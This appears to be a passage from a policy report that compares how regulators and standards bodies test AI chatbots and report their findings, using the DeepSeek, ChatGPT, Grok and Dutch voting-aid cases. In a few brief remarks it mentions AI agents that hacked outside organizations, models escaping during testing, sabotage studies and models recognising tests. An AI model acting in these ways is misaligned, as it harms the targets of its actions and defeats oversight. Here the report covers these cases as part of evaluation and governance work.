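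Anyone could have checked these findings by reading the policy and opening the website. But a company's documents may not accurately describe what it does. DeepSeek's policy mentioned recording typing patterns, which the company later said it had never done, and omitted transfers to Volcano that did take place. The Garante acted quickly on a service it had good reason to think unlawful, but it would have needed something like the PIPC's traffic analysis to discover an undisclosed transfer.

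In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner stated that DeepSeek unlawfully transferred users' data to China. The commissioner notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content, but neither company removed it. Christakis and Raj agree that the data goes to China but doubt that this is a "transfer" in the legal sense, a question that further testing of the app could not settle. European guidelines reserve that term for cases in which one organization sends data to another, and a user who types into DeepSeek's app gives the data to DeepSeek directly. They add that other duties, such as security and transparency, would still apply.

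Legal powers also matter less when the company is based abroad. The Garante's inspection powers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are of little use when DeepSeek's premises are in China. DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea and its service resumed there within ten weeks, whereas the Italian ban was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took South Korea more seriously partly because of the PIPC's record of tough enforcement.

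### The annulled ChatGPT fine

Two years earlier, in March 2023, the Garante had temporarily banned ChatGPT. It lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI added privacy notices and a way to opt out of training. The investigation continued, and in a decision dated 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* lists five alleged breaches by OpenAI: failing to notify the Garante of a data breach on 20 March 2023, having no legal basis for training its models on personal data, publishing an inadequate privacy policy, lacking age verification, and not running a campaign that the Garante had earlier ordered. An authority can decide all five from documents, the sign-up process and the company's answers, without measuring how often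 ChatGPT reveals personal data or gets facts about people wrong.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court held that Italy had no right to judge the company. The GDPR normally gives cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT or when the breach occurred, but it later set up a European base in Ireland.

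The judgment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the Garante's factual findings, so it does not prove that OpenAI complied with the law. The fine does not prove a violation either, because the decision that imposed it is void. The title of Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), which the law firm published as a client success, is accurate about who won, but readers could easily take it to mean more than that.

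The decision has also become harder to obtain. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the Garante removed it from its website after the suspension. Readers now have to rely on accounts from law firms and news sites, some of which have a stake in the case. Keeping the text online with a prominent notice of its status would be better, although a regulator has a reason not to display a decision it can't enforce.

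### The Dutch test of voting advice

Shortly before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting aids. The AP's *AP warns* (2025) reports that in over 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%.

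Voting aids match people's opinions on a list of statements with each party's positions, so a tester can invent a voter who agrees with one party on everything and know in advance which party a chatbot should recommend. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) found that the chatbots hardly ever recommended four parties, BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK, even to imaginary voters who agreed with one of them on everything.

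The 56% is less informative than this because it is not an error rate. For some voters, PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA is the correct answer. If the testers had spread their profiles evenly over ten parties, a perfect adviser would have put these two first 20% of the time, so at least 36% of the chatbots' recommendations would have been wrong. If more of the profiles had been PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA voters, the same 56% would be weaker evidence of error. The share of profiles for which each chatbot named the right party would have been a better headline figure.

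An average over four chatbots can also hide large differences between them. If each answered the same number of questions and one chose PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA 80% of the time, the other three averaged about 48%. A voter who uses one of those three learns little from the combined figure. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) named ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok among the chatbots and split the first choices into 30% for PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA, but these percentages also combine the chatbots' results.

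The uncertainty depends more on the number of different profiles than on the number of queries, because asking the same question repeatedly narrows the interval without adding new kinds of voter. With 100 independent profiles, the 95% confidence interval around 56% would run from about 46% to 65%, and with 1,000, from 53% to 59%. Fewer profiles are enough to support the finding about the invisible parties. If a chatbot never recommends CDA to 50 different voters who agree with the party completely, its true success rate with such voters is probably below 6%.

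The test doesn't show why the chatbots favored these parties. They may name whichever parties get the most attention. The Jakarta Post's *Don’t ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reported that PVV was leading the polls, with GroenLinks-PvdA and CDA closing in. Standing in the polls could explain the results for the first two parties, but CDA hardly appeared in the test, so it can't be the whole explanation.

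The authority's deputy head, Monique Verdier, said that chatbots "consistently fail" as a voting aid and that this affects the integrity of elections. The first claim is fair for supporters of parties that the chatbots rarely or never recommended. The second goes beyond the test, which measured chatbots' recommendations but not how many people follow them. Real voters may also ask vaguer questions than a tester who supplies a complete list of opinions, and could get different kinds of answers. The authority's practical advice was still sound, because voters could use a free tool designed for the purpose.

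### Repeating the Dutch test

This test is among the easiest to repeat of the official chatbot tests covered so far. It requires only ordinary accounts and the parties' published positions, and the answers are simple to score. The prompts describe voters' views on subjects such as taxes, so they are safe to publish, unlike the prompts that produced attack plans, which GAO had good reasons to withhold. To repeat the test exactly, an outsider would need the wording of the prompts and profiles, the order of the statements, the chatbot versions and dates, and whether the chatbots could search the web.

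Someone who repeated the Dutch test in December 2026 would probably get different numbers. The companies have released new models under the same product names, and some chatbots might now decline to recommend a party. The election is over, so the parties' positions are out of date. Newer models' training data may also include the election result or reports about the test.

A good repetition would therefore need both the original voter profiles and a new set, based on current party positions, that the testers keep private until afterward. A rerun of GAO's test would likewise need both old and new questions.

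### Canada's findings on Grok

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published on 11 June, is a full report on Grok. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for private companies. The commissioner opened the case on his own initiative in January, after news reports that people were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images.

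Few of the assessments compared here describe a product's parts and history as clearly as the commissioner's office did. The office distinguished the Grok feature inside the social network X, the @Grok account that replies in public threads, and the separate Grok app and website. It also dated the changes that mattered: Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face, replaced an earlier image model in July 2025, and an "Edit Image" button appeared on other people's pictures on X in late December.

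The office relied on the companies' written answers and public sources, and the report describes no test of Grok by the office itself. The central finding did not require one, because the companies stated that they had no process for obtaining the consent of the people in the pictures. The office concluded that, without that consent, the companies had broken the law.

The companies' main defense was that users, not the companies, collect and use the personal information when requesting an image. The commissioner's office answered that the companies had built and hosted the tool, made it available as part of their business, and received the photographs. This answer is reasonable for a hosted service, but it would be harder to apply to the developer of an open-weight image model that someone runs at home, because the developer would never receive the photograph.

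The number of such images Grok made is much less certain. The office cited press and nonprofit estimates of 1.8 million to 3 million sexualized images over about eleven days. X Corp., which runs the social network, reported removing 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada. These figures measure very different things, since most victims never learn of an image or report it. xAI, which develops Grok, said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for its own app.

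The commissioner took no position on how many images there were. Their existence, which the companies didn't deny, was enough to establish the violation. But the report later cites the "millions of images reported" as evidence that the safeguards were insufficient, so that conclusion relies partly on the disputed number. It would probably still hold with a much lower estimate, given how severe the harm is to each victim.

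The companies' claims of improvement were also hard to check. X Corp. said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The office rightly objected that the original total was unclear, so a large number could remain. If there had been a million images, for example, half a million would be left. The office also criticized the companies for taking over ten days to introduce the main technical fixes after starting their crisis procedure.

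The office found that the companies "have not, to date, demonstrated the effectiveness" of the later safeguards, which leaves open whether the safeguards work. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reported instead that the current safeguards were insufficient. It also reported that the commissioner had recommended suspending Grok, but the recommendation covered only the image tool, Grok Imagine.

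The office could have narrowed this gap with a small test. Staff could have used photographs of consenting adults to try the known workarounds on each of the three versions of Grok, recording the date and how many attempts succeeded. The test would have excluded images of children, which nobody could lawfully or ethically try to produce, and determined users might still have found new workarounds. But it would have given some evidence of whether the June safeguards were better than the January ones. Placing the burden of proof on the companies is fair, but the public has no answer until the companies meet it.

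The Canadian privacy commissioner's office handled the right of reply well. It shared its preliminary findings with the companies and described their objections and new measures in its final report. The companies refused to suspend Grok Imagine but accepted the other recommendations, including an annual independent audit with statistics on how well the safeguards work. They also promised quarterly reports. The commissioner can't fine them or force them to comply, and he has called for stronger powers, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

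### What regulators can demand and what they leave out

A regulator's most valuable power is access to what a company wrote before anything went wrong. In Canada, this included xAI's privacy impact assessment, an internal study of a product's risks. xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk and had not assessed the @Grok account separately, although its replies were public by default. GAO's investigators, who worked from ordinary accounts, could not have learned such information about a chatbot. A safety institute might, but only if the company chose to share it.

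Even a regulator with strong powers to demand records can't obtain a figure the company never recorded, as xAI's answer about its own app shows. The regulator can then order the company to start recording it, or run its own test. Data protection authorities have tended to ask for documents, while the EU's separate powers over general-purpose AI models also allow technical evaluation.

Regulators usually have to give reasons, which makes their decisions easier to dispute than a security agency's warning. For example, a reader who thinks users are responsible for Grok's images can find the paragraph in which the Canadian office disagrees. Appeal is a less reliable check on the facts. The Rome case lasted more than a year, but the court did not rule on whether ChatGPT's privacy policy was adequate, because a court that finds a decisive legal fault does not need to decide the remaining questions.

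Regulators often leave out the information needed to repeat their tests, such as the app version, the test logs and the failure rate. This is partly because the law doesn't require it. A company that sends even one user's prompts abroad without a legal basis has already broken the rule, so an error rate would add nothing to the case.

Ministries and schools also use these findings to decide whether a product is acceptable now. The PIPC's April results don't show whether the current DeepSeek app sends prompts to ByteDance. Regulators could show this by publishing a short note after each follow-up check with the app version, the date and the companies that received data. For Grok, the useful figures are the number of attempts to make a sexual image of a real person and the number that succeeded. A filter that stops 99% of attempts would still let through 10,000 images if users made a million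 attempts.

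## Existing standards for official evidence and AI test reports

Data protection law doesn't require regulators to report app versions or failure rates, but intelligence analysts, government auditors and testing laboratories have had to follow written rules about evidence for years. Those rules bind many officials but weren't written for chatbots. Since 2025, several groups have written new rules for AI tests. These suit AI models better, but almost nobody has to follow them.

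### Intelligence analysis

The main American standard is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Analysts who state a probability in words have to choose from a fixed set of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
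| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the US agencies' statement that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of distillation leaves a 20 to 45% chance that it wasn't. The House committee called DeepSeek's copying "highly likely", a term that isn't on the American list but that British intelligence analysts use for probabilities of 80 to 90%.

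ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which refers to the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. An analyst could have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but low confidence in an estimate of 90% based on one informant. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, assess other plausible explanations, and explain any change from earlier published analysis.

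A companion directive, ICD 206, requires analysts to cite their sources and describe what affects each source's credibility, such as its access or motives. Under this rule, the House committee would have had to mention, next to OpenAI's letter, that OpenAI competes with DeepSeek.

Both directives are in force, but they bind only the intelligence agencies. They cover the NSA and the FBI's intelligence branch but not CISA, so it is unclear how far the rules apply to the three agencies' joint advisory on distillation. The Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic came from its research and engineering office, which is not an intelligence agency. Enforcement is internal, and a company that an agency accuses has no role in it. Each agency reviews its own products, an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias, and ODNI prepares findings from its wider reviews for Congress.

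### Audits and published government information

GAO writes the US government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, and follows them itself. Federal law requires inspectors general to follow them too. Under the standards, auditors must have enough evidence, and it must be relevant, valid and reliable. Their records must be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the work to understand what they did.

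The report must describe the audit's scope and methods, including whether results from a sample apply to a wider population. Auditors must report the views of the audited body's officials. If auditors leave out sensitive information, they must disclose the omission and the reason. An outside team reviews each audit organization at least every three years. The latest edition, from 2024, applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

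These rules help explain why GAO was careful about the companies' replies and its small chatbot sample. They do not require recording a model's version, which GAO left out of its summary.

The Information Quality Act covers most of the executive branch, including NIST, but not Congress or GAO. The White House budget office's 2002 guidelines under the act require agencies to be open enough about the data and methods behind influential scientific or statistical information for qualified outsiders to reproduce the analysis. If other interests prevent such openness, the agency must run especially rigorous checks and disclose which ones it ran. That rule would suit CAISI's private benchmarks well, but it applies only if CAISI's evaluations count as influential, which the agency initially decides.

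Anyone affected by published information can ask the agency to correct it, and a 2019 update gives the agency 120 days to answer. In principle, DeepSeek could use this procedure to dispute a score. But a federal appeals court held in 2006 that the act creates no enforceable right to correct information. The guidelines also exempt press releases, and the Commerce Secretary made his claim about American dominance in a press release.

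The budget office's 2004 peer review bulletin also requires agencies to have influential scientific information reviewed before they publish it, and to publish the reviewers' report. Agencies can skip the review for some national security information when reviewing it would interfere with secrecy or speed. The guidelines and the bulletin are both still in force.

The British Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guidance on government analysis, in 2015 after errors in the award of a rail franchise. It divides responsibility between the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst, and an assurer who checks the work. Under the guidance, analysis should be repeatable, independent, realistic, objective, open about uncertainty and robust, and the amount of checking should match the stakes. The guidance covers AISI's work because AISI is part of a government department, but outsiders can't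 enforce it. Government analysts have since worked on a revised edition.

### Laboratory and AI testing standards

ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017, is the international standard for testing laboratories. A laboratory has to meet it only if it wants accreditation or if a law or contract requires it. The standard requires a laboratory to be impartial, show that its methods work and evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. The laboratory's report must identify the tested item unambiguously, give the method and dates, separate opinions from results, and state that the results apply only to the items tested. A report could meet the identification requirement by specifying a file of weights with a published checksum, but not by naming only "DeepSeek". The standard doesn't specify how to test a language model, so the laboratory would have to choose a method and justify it.

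NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests, is meant for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI. It covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST's list of CAISI's updates showed no final version by early December.

NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report that CAISI published in final form in 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model answers the same 70 correctly every time. Its accuracy on those 100 questions is exactly 70%. But if the questions are a random sample from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the larger set runs from about 60% to 78%. An agency that reported only the variation between runs, which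 is zero here, would make the estimate for the larger set look much more certain than it is.

CAISI recommends a method that estimates each question's difficulty and treats the questions as a sample, much like the one it used to score DeepSeek V4. CAISI tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published its own guide in July 2026. It built on CAISI's draft and wrote for evaluators who are independent of the developer. The most useful practices for official reports are:

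- Define what the test should measure before running it, and explain why the chosen benchmark measures that.
- Tune prompts and settings on one part of the questions and report results from another. As a starting point, the network suggests 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.
- Check automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample.
- Keep full logs, together with the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the test code and all settings.
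- Record whether the model's safeguards were on, and why.
- Report uncertainty, and any signs that the model recognized the test.

Testers can easily neglect the second practice. If they try 20 prompts on the same questions and report the best score, some of the model's apparent ability is luck. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in trying to get a model's best performance.

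STREAM, the 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, applies to developers' published model reports. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and scored the test, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, how people perform on the same task, and how the results affected their conclusions. STREAM is voluntary and does not cover cyberattacks or explosives.

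### The EU's power to evaluate models

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, can demand access to a model, while CAISI and AISI have to negotiate for it. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the office evaluate a model to check a company's compliance when the documents it has supplied are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The office has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need the company's consent.

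The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access can cover weights, source code, the servers that host the model and anything else the company's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record the test, which would help keep test questions private.

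The Commission may appoint outside experts. It must consider their ownership, staff and funding ties, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert who isn't independent.

A company also gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and can see the documents that the findings cite. But the regulation guarantees these rights only in proceedings that may end in a fine. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it has opened such proceedings.

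The regulation has no article on test methods, sample sizes, uncertainty or the publication of results. The Commission could therefore comply with the regulation and still run a poor test or leave the results of a good one unpublished. The EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but it applies to the companies that sign it, not to the Commission.

By the end of November 2026 the Commission had asked many questions but had apparently announced no Article 92 evaluation. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked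 outside organizations. It was unclear whether the act covers models that escape during testing.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later sent both companies further questions. It also describes an open letter from civil society groups, politicians and researchers urging the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations. Staffing may be one reason for the delay. The evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

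Standards for publishing AI test reports are still unsettled. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period. Its questions include when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should say if the missing material affects its conclusions.

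Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies' own criteria still partly determine what counts as safe and when to stop testing. No one requires companies to disclose these choices, and more access alone won't solve the problem.

### Rewriting a vague finding

Consider the sentence "DeepSeek censors 85% of its answers to spread Chinese propaganda." It is a blunter version of what the House committee wrote, and it combines a measurement with a judgment about motive. The testing standards can repair the measurement:

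In January 2025, the software company Promptfoo sent DeepSeek R1 1,360 prompts on about 68 subjects sensitive in China, through the routing service OpenRouter. It counted 1,156 answers (85%) as censored because they lacked the marker that closes the model's reasoning. The 95% confidence interval is 83% to 87% if the answers are independent, and about 78% to 90% if answers on the same subject have a correlation of 0.5. Promptfoo chose prompts likely to provoke censorship. It did not test ordinary requests, DeepSeek's app, or any other model for comparison.

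The wider interval follows AI 800-3 and accounts for correlation among prompts on the same subject. With 20 prompts per subject and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, times what it would be for independent prompts. The 1,360 prompts then provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Anyone could estimate the actual correlation from Promptfoo's published results.

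The intelligence standards can repair the claim about motive. The probabilities below are illustrative:

> DeepSeek very likely trained R1 to avoid or rebut criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. We have high confidence in this judgment because Promptfoo and CAISI found the behavior with different methods, and CAISI ran the weights itself. Promptfoo sells testing software and benefits from publicity, but it published its data. The White House had instructed CAISI to look for such behavior. DeepSeek likely did this mainly to comply with Chinese rules on AI output. It is unlikely that the main motive was to influence foreign readers. We have low confidence in both estimates because we have seen no internal DeepSeek documents. We assume that the company chose this behavior rather than just inheriting it from Chinese training text. We would reconsider if we saw evidence that DeepSeek censors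 more heavily in foreign languages than in Chinese.

Each set of standards adds different things:

- **Testing standards:** the model, the host and the date, the number and origin of the prompts, the scoring rule, the uncertainty, and the uses that the test didn't cover.
- **Intelligence standards:** the interests of each source, a defined probability, a separate statement of confidence, an explicit assumption, a competing explanation, and the evidence that would change the judgment.

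The rewritten version is far too long for a headline, but a short headline can still be accurate, such as "DeepSeek R1 censored 85% of prompts designed to provoke censorship." Neither version includes a response from DeepSeek, and only the auditing standards would have encouraged the writer to get one.

The rewriting also doesn't show whether a missing marker is a good sign of censorship. Someone would have to check that by reading a random sample of the answers, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for any automated grading. The 85% would be reasonably reliable if readers agreed with the rule on 95 of 100 answers, but if they agreed on only 70, the precise interval around it would be of little use.

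### What the standards leave out

| Standard | Who has to follow it | Status, December 2026 | Duty to publish findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 and 206 | US intelligence agencies | In force | None |
| Yellow Book | GAO, inspectors general, some other auditors | 2024 edition in force | Auditors must deliver reports to officials, not always to the public |
| Information Quality Act guidelines and peer review bulletin | Most US executive agencies | In force | Applies only to what an agency chooses to publish |
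| Aqua Book | UK government analysts, as guidance | In use | No general duty |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories that want or need accreditation | 2017 edition | None; results are normally confidential to the customer |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Nobody | Draft | None |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Nobody | Published | None |
| International network's guide | Nobody | Published July 2026 | None |
| STREAM | Nobody | Published 2025 | Covers reports that developers publish anyway |
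| EU Regulation 2026/1755 | The Commission, its experts and AI providers | In force since 10 August | None |

No standard in the table binds a congressional committee, although its reports can lead to a ban. The American and British rules don't apply to the Czech or Taiwanese agencies either. Data protection authorities follow administrative law, which protects a company's right to be heard but doesn't require a sample size.

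Standards written in mandatory language can still be voluntary. NIST uses the word "shall" in a draft on AI documentation, but explains that the word only defines what an organization must do if it claims to conform. NIST (2026) also lists among its tasks publishing guidelines for federal agencies that conduct their own AI evaluations. Such guidelines could fill a gap, but an agency could presumably still ignore them.

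The international network's guide covers automated tests that mostly measure capability. It excludes attempts to get past safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much AI helps people, and it leaves problems specific to agents to other documents. The findings that attract the most attention, which are GAO's chatbot test, CAISI's jailbreaking and hijacking results, and AISI's studies of sabotage, all fall wholly or partly outside the guide.

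NIST has published two drafts of further guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps users, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is broader, and its comment period closed on 6 October.

Several of the older standards also assume that the product stays the same. A laboratory that tests a helmet under ISO/IEC 17025 can keep the helmet, and a second laboratory can test another from the same batch, but an agency can't keep a copy of GPT-5. The Aqua Book's idea of repeatable analysis, where the same inputs give the same outputs, suits a spreadsheet better than a hosted model. According to the network, a model's answers can vary even with its randomness setting at zero, partly because of how the host groups requests.

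Under the AI standards, testers record the tested model's version and settings, which identifies the model but doesn't preserve it. This matters more for government findings than for research papers, because a ban or purchasing rule can stay in force long after the tested version is no longer available.

### The objection to checklists

Checklists can reward agencies for paperwork instead of good tests. An agency could name the exact model, report a confidence interval, list ten limitations and still use a benchmark unrelated to its conclusion. Documentation also takes staff time that could be spent looking for broken tasks. The international network acknowledges a related danger, that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators toward whatever a machine can score easily.

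Agencies may also ignore the checklist. In The Cipher Brief, a former intelligence analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only "a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework". The analyst called the probability scale restrictive and cumbersome, and wrote that the most useful intelligence often reaches officials by email or phone. This is one person's recollection, and it seems to be about the scale more than the sourcing rules. But if analysts neglect a mandatory standard that comes with annual training, voluntary standards for AI tests may be followed no more often.

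Medicine has better data. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 clinical trials in five leading journals that had all endorsed the same reporting guideline. In 58 of them, the published outcomes differed from the planned ones enough to need a correction, so endorsing the guideline didn't make the journals enforce it. But the researchers could find the discrepancies only because the trials' plans were on record, largely because medical journal editors and lawmakers separately require trials to register publicly. Similarly, the main argument for checklists is that they can give outsiders enough information to discover that a test is unsound, even though they can't make it sound.

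AI test reporting shows a small sign of improvement. CAISI didn't report the American models' safeguard settings on its DeepSeek V4 page in May 2026, but it did in its GLM-5.2 report in July. The network's guide, which calls for evaluators to document these settings, came out the same month. The guide may not have caused the change, since a 21-page report has more room for such details than a web page.

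A standard is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone when it requires work that could reveal an agency's mistakes, such as comparing the automated grader with human judgments, testing a second model as a baseline, or publishing the list of benchmarks before the test. These checks are much harder to fake than a discussion of limitations, which anyone can write as a paragraph of boilerplate.

Cost is a fair concern for small teams, and the network does not specify which practices they should prioritize. Saving the exact model version and the full outputs would be a good place to start, because it takes almost no effort during a test and nobody can recover them once the developer has replaced the model.
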